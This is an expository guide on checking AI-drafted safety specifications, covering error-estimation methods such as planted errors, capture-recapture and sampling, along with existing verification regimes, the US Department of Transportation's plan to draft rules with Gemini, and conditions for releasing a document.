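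When a person and a program both check a specification, the order matters. If the program goes first, its alerts save the person time but may make unmarked items seem correct. If the person goes first, the program can't influence their judgment, but they have to check everything. A reasonable compromise is to run the program first on ordinary items, but have the person record an answer for each safety limit before seeing any alerts.

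### Checking one safety limit

Suppose a draft says that the small vessel's relief valve shall open at 12 bar. The correct requirement is 12 bar up to 50 °C and 9 bar ± 0.3 bar above that, so the draft has lost a condition. Two engineers can check the limit as follows:

1. **Write the question without the answer.** A coordinator asks, "At what pressure must the small vessel's relief valve open above 50 °C?" The question comes from a list of safety limits based on the sources, so the engineers will get it even if the draft omits the limit. Nakata warns that if finishing one task is what triggers a check, forgetting the task means that nobody does the check either.

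2. **Look up the source.** The first engineer finds the answer in the valve calculation without opening the draft, and records "9 bar ± 0.3 bar above 50 °C" with the edition and page.

3. **Work out the limit another way.** The second engineer sees neither the draft nor the first answer. Rearranging the formula for wall thickness gives the highest pressure the vessel can carry, P = 2St ÷ D. If the wall is 8 mm thick, the diameter is 800 mm and the permitted stress above 50 °C is 48 MPa, then P = 2 × 48 × 8 ÷ 800 = 0.96 MPa, or 9.6 bar. A real calculation would use the vessel code's full formula.

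4. **Compare the answers.** The coordinator puts both beside the draft. The source's highest permitted opening pressure, 9.3 bar, is below 9.6, so the two answers are compatible. The draft's 12 bar is not. If the valve calculation had also said 12 bar, only the second engineer's work would have exposed the error.

5. **Settle differences from the documents.** Both engineers keep their original answers on record and show where each came from. The more senior engineer's answer doesn't win by default. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and the same could easily happen with engineers.

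6. **List what both answers relied on.** Here, both may have used the permitted stress from the same design sheet. If that figure belongs to a different alloy, both answers could be wrong and still agree. One engineer therefore looks it up in the materials standard and confirms from the purchase records which alloy the vessel is made of.

7. **Read the corrected clause.** After the author corrects the draft, the engineer who looked up the source compares the new wording with it, including "shall", the tolerance and both temperature conditions. The limit stays open in the register until this is done.

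## Estimating how many errors remain after review

Anyone who relies on the specification needs to know how many errors the reviewers missed. Reviewers can estimate this by planting errors, by comparing what two people found, or by checking a random sample of items. Each method depends on assumptions that often fail, usually making the estimate too low.

### Planting errors

The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds is an estimate of the detection rate. If real errors are equally hard to find, then

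total real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found.

Suppose the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones. The detection rate is 75%, so the draft had about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 real errors, and about 3 remain.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer finds 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 51% to 91%. Finding 9 real errors would then suggest a total of 10 to 18, with 1 to 9 remaining. In a teaching example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted errors. This narrows the interval to 63% to 81%, so 9 real errors found would suggest a total of 11 to 14. These ranges understate the uncertainty, because chance also affects how many of the real errors the reviewer finds.

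Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a later objection that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer finds 75% of the planted errors but only 45% of the real ones, the 9 real errors found imply a total of 20, so 11 remain instead of the 3 that the method estimates.

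Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones because they contradict the text around them. Alharbi, for example, planted numerical errors by changing a value in a paper's abstract or introduction so that it disagreed with the results. A real error may appear consistently throughout a document. A tester could imitate this by changing the relief valve's pressure from 12 to 14 bar everywhere and recalculating the wall thickness to match. Errors that reviewers caught in earlier drafts are better still, because a writer or a model actually made them.

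The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 miscopied numbers, all of which the reviewer found, and 10 lost conditions, of which the reviewer found 5. If the 9 real errors found were 4 miscopied numbers and 5 lost conditions, the estimated total is 4 ÷ 1 + 5 ÷ 0.5 = 14, which leaves 5 errors, all lost conditions. Using the overall rate of 75% would give a total of 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12, which leaves only 3.

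A detection rate measured on a copy with many planted errors may not apply to another draft with few errors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on programs with different numbers of security flaws. In C programs, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but 46% when each had nine. People may show the opposite pattern, since they tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This affects the estimate for the reviewed copy less, because the reviewer looked for the real and planted errors in the same reading.

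### Keeping planted errors out of the release

A planted error left in the released specification could injure someone. *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a blog post by the software testing company QATestLab, calls forgotten planted errors the main problem with the method. It advises planting errors only in a separate version and checking twice that they have been removed.

It is safest to keep planted errors out of a specification's master document. A coordinator makes a copy, marks every page of it as a test version, and plants the errors there. The coordinator also keeps a list of each error's register row, correct value and planted value. After the review, the author enters the corrections for real errors in the master one by one and never pastes text from the copy.

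Before release, a program compares the master's register with its pre-test version. Every difference must match an approved correction, and every row on the coordinator's list must show its correct value. A second person then repeats the comparison on the file to be released. The test copy must stay out of any folder that the drafting tool searches, or the tool could retrieve a planted value and put it in the next draft.

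### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of errors in a draft if two people review the draft separately.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. The 10 errors the second reviewer found should then be about half of the total, so the draft had about 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

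The mathematician George Pólya published a general argument for this in 1975, as Klazar recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025). If a draft has e errors and the two reviewers find each one with probabilities p and q, they find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, about c = pqe errors are on both lists. Then

ab ÷ c = (pe × qe) ÷ pqe = e.

The two reviewers can have different detection rates, but each must be as likely to find one error as any other. Klazar proves that, for independent reviewers, the formula becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy for a text with only 20 errors.

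The simple formula fails if the lists have no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this and reduces the bias in small samples:

total ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1.

In the example, this gives a total of 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1 = 19.4 errors. Reviewers have already found 16, so an estimated 3.4 remain. With the usual variance formula, a rough 95% interval for the total runs from 16 to about 25, so between zero and nine errors could remain even if every assumption holds.

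The reviewers have to remove false alarms before comparing their lists. If the first list had three false alarms in addition to its 12 real errors, the simple formula would give 15 × 10 ÷ 6 = 25 instead of 20.

The estimate also depends on recognizing when two findings are the same error. One reviewer may report a wrong pressure in clause 5.2, and the other the wrong wall thickness calculated from it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every one of several incomplete logs. In one simulated setting, the 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when a program matched records by what the action did. Nothing in the output showed that the intervals were unreliable. For a specification, the register's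 row identifiers make matching easier, but someone still has to decide which findings have a common cause.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

Reviewers often find the same errors easy or hard to spot. In the earlier example, where everyone finds 90 errors and nobody finds the other 10, the formula estimates a total of 90 × 90 ÷ 90 = 90 errors, which implies that none remain. The large overlap can't show how many errors both reviewers were unable to see, even though it looks like evidence that both reviews were thorough.

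*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated reviews of a document with 30 errors. In the cases below, each of two reviewers had a 45% chance of finding an easy error and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. The simulated organization wanted a second review if the first had found less than 57% of the errors, and used Chapman's formula to decide.

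| Hard errors among the 30 | Median estimate of the total | Correct decisions about a second review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% too low | 82% |
| 10 | 33% too low | 22% |
| 20 | 57% too low | 20% |

When 10 or 20 errors were hard to find, the reviewers usually found too few, but Chapman's formula usually indicated that they had found enough. El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend it as the best of the six formulas they tested for two reviewers, because using it was generally better than never doing a second review, which is a low standard for a document that people's lives depend on.

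Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on reviews by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents were requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. The researchers had put 15 to 29 known errors back into each document, which people had made while writing it or discovered later in development. They applied six estimators to every possible team of two to six reviewers.

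With two reviewers, the three estimators whose results varied least were 36% to 52% too low in the median. With three reviewers, they were 28% to 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. For four or more, they recommend the jackknife, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k reviewers,

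total ≈ different errors found + errors found by only one reviewer × (k − 1) ÷ k.

If four reviewers find 20 different errors and 8 of these were found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3 ÷ 4 = 26. Many errors found by only one reviewer suggest that there are others nobody found.

Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates for two and three reviewers by the amount past estimates had been wrong, but this didn't work for individual documents. The corrected estimate was still too low where the original was far too low, and too high where the original was nearly right. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a method that first sorts the errors and then applies a factor based on experience. However, their reviewers were looking for spelling and grammar errors in ordinary text.

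A simpler method, asking reviewers to estimate what share of the errors they have found, may work just as well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors made such estimates, and the median error of the estimates was zero. The method takes almost no effort, though nobody can check how reviewers arrived at their estimates.

Reviewers with different specialties can make the estimate too high. If a vessel designer finds 12 errors, an operator finds 10 and only one is on both lists, the simple formula gives a total of 120, but the overlap may be small because they looked for different things. The same can happen with a person and a language model, since *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of scientific papers. Two language models are more likely to make the estimate too low, because they may share the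 same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models each repeated at least 80 of 84 confident errors made by another AI judge. Theodoro cites an attempt to count labelling errors by capture-recapture with language models as judges. The intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

Walia and Carver (2008), in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, found that the method also needs a document with at least 10 to 23 errors, depending on the estimator. A draft that a program and a language model have already checked may have only two or three left. Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for an early draft than for a final check, and a low estimate is weak evidence that few errors remain. A high estimate from reviewers with similar expertise is a good reason to review the draft again.

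### What a sample can prove

Suppose one item in a specification of N items is wrong, and an engineer checks n items chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes the wrong item is n ÷ N, so the engineer has to check 95% of the items for a 95% chance of including it. If more items are wrong, a smaller sample gives the same chance of including at least one of them.

| Wrong items among 5,000 | Items to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
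|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | About 3,880 |
| 10 | About 1,290 |
| 100 | About 150 |

These figures assume that the engineer recognizes every wrong item in the sample. If there is a single wrong item, an engineer who overlooks a third of errors has a 67% chance of finding it, even after checking all 5,000 items. The figures also assume that the engineer picks items individually. If the sample consists of whole pages and all 10 errors are in one table on one page, checking 26% of the pages gives a 26% chance of finding any of them.

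If a sample of n items has no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. At an error rate of p, the chance that all n items are correct is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

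After 300 correct items, the error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 47 errors among the other 4,700 items. Under the rule of three, lowering that limit to one error in 5,000 takes 15,000 correct items, but the specification has only 5,000. The rule assumes an unlimited number of items, so the fraction of items checked (n ÷ N) is the better guide when a sample covers most of a document.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against the common misuse of treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of future events. Suppose 300 items are correct and the same tool then drafts 300 more. If the true error rate is 1%, the new items have three errors on average, and the chance of more than three is about 35%.

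Similar reasoning helps when a reviewer finds no real errors. The formula for planted errors would then estimate a total of zero, but the reviewer may have missed some. If the reviewer detects 75% of errors, there is still about a 5% chance of finding none when the expected number of errors is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4. The reviewer would miss about a quarter of these, so the upper limit for the expected number of remaining errors is about one.

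Reviewing a sample can expose a bad draft with little effort, and it can also measure how many errors a check misses. In the cardiology study, for example, the physician reviewed a sample of the claims that the checking model had accepted. Checking only a sample may also be enough for items whose errors would only cause inconvenience.

Someone has to check every safety-critical item, meaning any item where an error could injure or kill someone, because a sample can miss errors. If one of 100 safety limits is wrong, checking 50 of them at random misses it half the time.

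### Combining a chain of checks

A draft usually goes through several checks, and each finds some of the errors the previous ones missed. The detection rates in this example are assumed, not measured.

| Check | Assumed share found of the errors still there | Expected errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Program | 50% | 5 |
| Language model | 60% | 2 |
| Reader | 50% | 1 |

An average of one remaining error doesn't mean that every such draft has exactly one. If errors occur independently, the number remaining approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen. With an average of m, the chance of no errors is e^−m, where e is about 2.718. Then

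chance of at least one error = 1 − e^−m.

The three checks have removed 90% of the errors, but if the expected number remaining is one (m = 1), there is still a 63% chance that the document contains at least one error.

Even this estimate may be optimistic, because a reader who finds half of the errors in an unchecked draft may find a much smaller share after the program and the model have removed the easy ones. If the reader finds only 20% of the errors they missed, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 errors remain on average, and the chance of at least one is 80%.

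Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average of about 0.05 remaining errors. If an average of one error remains now, this would take five more readers who each find half of what is left. If the average is 1.6, it would take 16 more readers who each find a fifth. Adding more checks of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a document safe.

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, explains why using a single average detection probability is misleading. If a draft starts with an average of λ errors and every reading finds each remaining error with probability p, then an average of λ(1 − p)^k remain after k readings. When some errors are harder to find than others, using the average probability for p gives too low a number after two or more readings. For example, suppose a reader has a 90% chance of finding each of five errors and a 50% chance of finding each of five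 others. With the 70% average, the formula predicts 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 errors after three readings. The correct figure is 5 × 0.1³ + 5 × 0.5³ = 0.63, more than twice as many. Tierney suggests sorting errors into groups that are about equally hard to find and keeping a separate count for each.

Corrections can also add errors. The chain in the table finds nine errors on average. If one correction in ten is wrong, the corrections add 0.9 errors and almost double the number that remain, so someone has to check the corrected rows too.

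The starting figure of 10 errors is a planning estimate that should change once results arrive. If the three checks together find 18 errors instead of the expected 9, and they do catch 90% of errors, the draft had about 20 and about 2 remain. The checks may have caught less than 90%, in which case more remain.

### Weighting by consequence

So far every error has counted the same, but a wrong relief valve pressure, unlike a wrong paint code, can kill someone. To account for this, the checker multiplies the expected number of errors in each group of items by a weight for how much harm one error in that group could do.

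Suppose one error is expected to remain among 5,000 items, and each item is equally likely to contain it. The weights in this example are again assumptions.

| Worst result of an error | Items | Expected errors | Weight | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 100 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Damaged equipment | 900 | 0.18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Delay or extra work | 4,000 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |

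The first group has 2% of the items but almost 90% of the weighted risk. Recalculating its 100 items takes about 50 hours, as estimated earlier, and reduces the weighted risk by 10 if it finds half of the errors. Spending the same 50 hours on 3,000 items from the last group, at one minute each and with the same detection rate, would reduce it by only 0.3. The choice doesn't depend on exactly how much worse a death is than a delay, which nobody can say. With a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, recalculating the first group would still reduce the risk by 1, which is more than 0.3.

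Tierney gives a stopping rule for proofreading that leads to the same priorities. Another reading is worthwhile as long as the expected number of errors found, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceeds the cost of the reading. The recalculation would find only 0.01 errors on average, but it is still worth 50 hours of work if a missed error could kill someone.

An engineer who knows the equipment should sort the items by what would happen if each were wrong in the more dangerous direction. For example, a vessel wall that is too thin may burst, whereas extra thickness wastes steel. A number's unit, tolerance and conditions belong in the same group as the number, and so does a cross-reference to the test that would reveal a faulty valve. The engineer should sort the list of required provisions the same way, because leaving out the relief valve is worse than giving it a slightly wrong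 pressure.

Ranking items by how likely they are to be wrong, rather than by the consequences of an error, helps reviewers find more errors per hour, but reviewing only the top-ranked items misses many. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations of Pali texts by their estimated risk of error. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught an estimated 40% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% would have caught an estimated 63%. A panel of language models decided what counted as an error.

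*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

error rate among unreviewed items = original error rate × (1 − share of errors reviewed) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed).

If a specification has 10 errors in 5,000 items and its ranking works as well as the one for the translations, reviewing the riskiest 1,000 items covers four of the errors. The other six are among the remaining 4,000 items, so the error rate there is 6 ÷ 4,000 = 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% for the whole specification. Reviewers can use a ranking by likelihood of error to decide which ordinary items to check first, but a low rank doesn't justify skipping a safety-critical item.

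## Choosing a verification regime and deciding on release

Several industries have rules about who must check safety-related work and how. These rules predate AI drafting, but an organization verifying an AI draft can borrow a good deal from them.

### What existing regimes require

The first row of the table covers US reactor design, the second covers electronic control systems that protect people (such as an automatic shutdown), and the third covers aircraft software. The last two columns are judgments based on how each procedure works, not measurements.

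| Regime | Required check | Who must be independent | Likely to catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design verification (10 CFR 50 Appendix B, ASME NQA-1) | Design review, alternative calculation or test | The verifier from the original designer | Wrong inputs, unsuitable methods, implausible results | Miscopied values that the verifier doesn't compare with a source |
| Functional safety assessment (IEC 61508) | A judgment, based on evidence, of whether the system is safe enough | A separate person, department or organization, depending on the consequences | Missing safety functions, skipped steps, weak evidence | Single wrong entries in documents that the assessor only samples |
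| Aircraft software verification (DO-178C, DO-330) | Tracing from requirements to code and tests | The verifier from the developer, for the most critical objectives | Lost requirements, code that doesn't match them | A wrong requirement that the software follows correctly |
| Standards committee ballot and enquiry | Comments and votes from national standards bodies | Nobody, since a country's experts may have helped write the draft | Unclear or impractical requirements | Plausible wrong values |
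| Notice and comment on US federal rules | A published proposal, public comments and a reasoned final rule | Nobody, though anyone may comment | Errors that affect someone who reads closely | Errors that no commenter looks for |

Appendix B lets the verifier work for the same organization as the designer. NQA-1, a quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, normally lets the designer's supervisor verify the design only if the supervisor didn't set the design inputs or dictate the approach. By the same reasoning, an engineer who chose the source documents and wrote the prompts for an AI draft shouldn't verify it. A second language model wouldn't satisfy Appendix B, because the rule calls for verification by "individuals or groups".

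IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessment when a failure could do more harm. An independent person may do the assessment if a failure could cause a minor injury, but a separate organization must do it if a failure could kill many people. For harms in between, the standard often gives two levels of independence and calls for the stricter one when the design is new or complex, or when the organization has little experience with similar designs. Most organizations have little experience with AI drafting, so they have good reason to choose the stricter level.

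DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 30 of them require independence. It sets 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects, and two of those require independence. DO-178C's companion, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use. If a tool replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the tool needs qualification, which means documented evidence that it works as intended.

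If a person traces every value in a draft, the reliability of the language model that wrote it matters much less. But if reviewers skip items because a checking model raised no alert, the organization needs evidence of how many errors that model misses. That evidence goes out of date when the provider changes the model, so the organization should stay on a fixed version and repeat its test with planted errors after every change.

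At ISO, national bodies normally have 12 weeks to comment and vote on a draft standard. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Voting is a good way to decide what a limit ought to be, but a poor way to check whether the draft's 14 bar matches the calculation, because each voter may assume that someone else has checked. A committee that drafts with a language model should therefore finish tracing the values before the ballot starts.

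Public comment on a federal rule has a similar weakness, although the agency has to publish more. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) explains that agencies must disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule. A pipeline operator can then compare a proposed pressure limit with the study that supports it, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

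### The Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air, gas pipelines from exploding and trains with toxic cargo on the rails.

More than 100 employees saw a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency announces a planned rule. But one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which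 is the binding part, where a wrong number would do the most harm.

Three attendees said the presenter seemed little worried about invented content because staff would catch it. Another recalled the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble, the part that explains the rule, "word salad".

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted a rule to go from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," and, "We want good enough."

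Some alarmed staff told ProPublica that writing rules takes expertise in the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another said the presenter seemed to expect staff "to proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to check drafts, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys.

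The 20-minute and 80% to 90% figures are officials' claims, and ProPublica's sources mention no test behind them. Faster drafting also does little to shorten checking. At one minute an item, one person needs about ten working days to trace 5,000 items. That fits a 30-day schedule for one rule, but five such rules at once would need five people, or about 50 working days from one person. "Good enough" may be a sensible standard for background paragraphs in a preamble, but not for a pressure limit.

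ProPublica also reported that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Since January, the department has published mostly policy. The Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, argues that AI-assisted rulemaking will give innovators "a faster and clearer path to market", but gives no error rate for AI drafts.

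The department's AI policy, an order dated 26 August 2026, requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a final action document (Department of Transportation, 2026). It doesn't require that employee to be someone other than the person who produced the draft, or to trace values to their sources. The order says oversight should increase with the impact of the use. It counts AI output as high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety, so safety limits in a draft rule could well qualify.

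The signed order also gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". A simple search for placeholders would have found this unfinished entry, regardless of who drafted the order.

Under the same order, the department deletes prompts and AI outputs after seven days, but staff must first archive anything that counts as a record. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) recommends that reviewers have the prompts available. A review that takes months can follow that advice only if someone saves the prompts within the first week.

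The department also uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In the report, former officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI played a part, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making. Sorting comments this way also poses a safety risk, because the agency may miss a correction if a commenter points out a wrong limit and the software files the comment under general opposition.

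The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar ambitions. In the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, its AI chief, Flanders, lists first drafts, rulemaking support and licence application reviews among the agency's uses of AI. In the plan, the agency promises stronger governance and risk management but sets no specific procedure for checking AI-drafted text.

### The dispute over AI drafting

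Supporters of AI drafting point first to speed. The Everstar tool did weeks of work in a day, and the Idaho analysts expected to save about half of the writing time. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports larger savings, 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour, but for a different task. It proposes that AI agents handle routine exchanges between an applicant and the regulator. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95% of such exchanges raised no issue that would block a licence. The same slides also project a fall from seven years to 15 months, or 82%, so the 65% and 82% figures presumably have different baselines. None of these slides' figures show how long it takes to draft or check a safety analysis.

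Supporters also expect more consistent documents, but the evidence is mixed. Reports were highly consistent when a program inserted fixed claims, but the Idaho tool produced sections that contradicted each other. Supporters propose expert review to catch the remaining errors. Review helps, but even the physicists missed about a third of the planted errors.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the government to ban the use of AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even small errors can compromise safety and lead to widespread radiation exposure. The paper relies on *Fission for Algorithms*, in which Guerra and Khlaaf make the case in detail.

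One argument against having a language model write the analysis is that licensing is mainly meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks, not to produce documents. They gain much of that understanding by working through the analysis, so if a model writes it, the company may have the document without the understanding. More accurate models wouldn't solve this, but a company could reduce the problem by having its engineers write the safety argument and set the limits, and using the model only for descriptive sections.

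Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on accuracy is weaker because it is old. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. The models answered from memory, while a drafting tool works from source documents. Newer models also do much better, but roughly 5% of the claims in the cardiology answers were wrong, which would still be far too many for a safety specification.

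They also cite a review by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman, of proposals to have language models write safety arguments. In March 2025 the pair found no substantiated evidence that the models could do this properly, and no study that compared the costs of different methods. They warned that automation changes people's work in a way that "might set the human up to fail". The experiments on rare errors and automation bias support that concern.

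The two sides disagree most directly about whether checking takes up all the time that AI drafting saves. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that careful review of an AI draft would take longer than writing without AI. Skerry expects the same for federal rules, because people would have to verify each item and also look for whatever the model left out. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but that trial tested tools from early 2025 on programming tasks. Nobody appears to have timed both the drafting and the full checking of a safety specification.

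Whether tracing every item leaves any time saved depends on how long each item takes to trace. Suppose a specification with 5,000 items takes 1,000 hours to write by hand and a language model halves that, which saves 500 hours. Tracing would use 83 of those hours at one minute per item and all 500 at six minutes. One minute is realistic when the draft cites the exact passage and the checker can open it with a click, but tracing could easily take six minutes when the checker has to search for the passage.

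A hand-written draft needs checking too, so only the extra work is a drawback of using the model. But a human author who has just looked up a value can note its source in a few seconds, and is less likely to include a value without a source.

Ascher's essay takes a position between the two sides that fits this evidence well, advising agencies not to use a language model where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule agrees with one court decision, but would struggle to verify that it agrees with all relevant precedent. Similarly, an engineer can easily check that a pressure matches a cited calculation, but checking that "no other standard applies to this vessel" requires repeating the search for standards, so the engineer may as well write that statement. Ascher also argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than people can review,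 the opposite of what Zerzan called "flooding the zone".

The evidence justifies refusing to release a draft that nobody has had time to check, but not banning all AI drafting of safety documents.

### Three levels of checking

The scheme below assigns each item a level according to the worst likely result of an error. It combines the methods from earlier sections with ideas from the existing regimes. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

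| | Level 1: delay or extra work | Level 2: damaged equipment or minor injury | Level 3: death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | A source for every item; a person compares a random sample | A person compares every item with its source | As level 2, and back to the original calculation, test or drawing |
| Programs | Units, cross-references, table against text | Also recalculation and plausible ranges | Also a solver for conflicting limits |
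| Model checks | One model, with the source | One model from a different developer than the drafting model | Two models from different developers, one of which never sees the draft |
| Human checks | The author settles the alerts | A reviewer who did not prompt or edit the draft | One engineer finds the value in the source, another works it out by a different method, and neither sees the draft first |
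| Remaining errors | An upper limit from the sample | An estimate from planted errors, by type | As level 2, plus a list of everything that both engineers relied on |
| Sign-off | The author | The reviewer | An engineer from another department, or another organization if many people could die |

After an engineer assigns the levels, a second engineer should review levels 1 and 2 for items that belong higher, because an item wrongly placed in level 1 may never get a human check. Doubtful items go up a level. The search for omissions should cover required provisions at every level. The highest level in the document determines the sign-off for the whole document.

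The earlier example has 4,000 items in level 1, 900 in level 2 and 100 in level 3. With assumed times, the work might look like this.

| Task | Items | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign levels | 5,000 | 10 seconds | 14 |
| Compare a sample from level 1 | 300 | 1 minute | 5 |
| Compare all of level 2 | 900 | 1 minute | 15 |
| Find level 3 values in the source | 100 | 5 minutes | 8 |
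| Work out level 3 values another way | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| Settle alerts | 179 | 5 minutes | 15 |
| Total | | | 107 |

The total leaves out building the register, searching for omissions, testing with planted errors and making corrections. More than half of the time deliberately goes to 2% of the items, which makes the check on level 1 weaker. Even if all 300 sampled items are correct, about 37 errors could remain among the other 3,700. An organization that can't accept that many should compare all 4,000 items, which adds about 62 hours.

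If AI did 80% to 90% of the work on a 1,000-hour document, as a presenter estimated, people would have 100 to 200 hours for the rest. The tasks in the table would take at least half of that time, not counting the time needed to decide what the limits should be.

### Deciding on release

Even at level 3, some risk remains after two human checks. Suppose each engineer misses a third of the errors. The table shows the chance that at least one error remains among the 100 level 3 items, calculated with the formulas for dependence and remaining errors from earlier sections.

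| Share of items wrong in the draft | Independent checks | Highly dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% |

The programs and models should lower these figures, but by an unknown amount. A further independent check that finds nothing would reduce the 20% to about 7%. If it finds an error, the earlier checks missed that error and may have missed others of the same type.

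The person who signs should therefore release the specification only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every item in levels 2 and 3 has a source, a recorded comparison and no open question. Every gap that the drafting tool marked is closed.
- Every alert has a decision and a reason, including the alerts that turned out to be false.
- The most recent complete check of level 3 found no errors. If it found one, someone corrects it, looks for similar errors and repeats the check with a different person or method.
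- Every requirement in the sources and the template has a clause or a reason for its absence.
- The estimates for levels 1 and 2 are below limits that the organization set before checking began. Otherwise a tired team will be tempted to accept whatever number it gets.
- No planted error remains in the document.
- The register extracted from the file that users will receive matches the approved one. Converting a document for publication can drop a minus sign or a table heading.

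If a condition fails, the organization can delay the release or remove the affected part, provided the rest is safe without it. For example, it could release a specification for the vessel without the clause on paint, but not without the clause on the relief valve.

A deadline is no reason to waive a level 3 condition. If managers want to release the document anyway, they should have to record which condition they are waiving, who accepts the risk and what else protects people in the meantime. For example, a bench test of every relief valve against the original calculation would catch a wrong setting before the vessel went into service.

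### Changes just before release

A small late change can undo all of this work. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. A change during construction replaced these with two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, but the engineers approved the drawings without calculating it. Federal investigators found that even the original connection fell well short of the building code, so a proper check of the change might have exposed the older error too.

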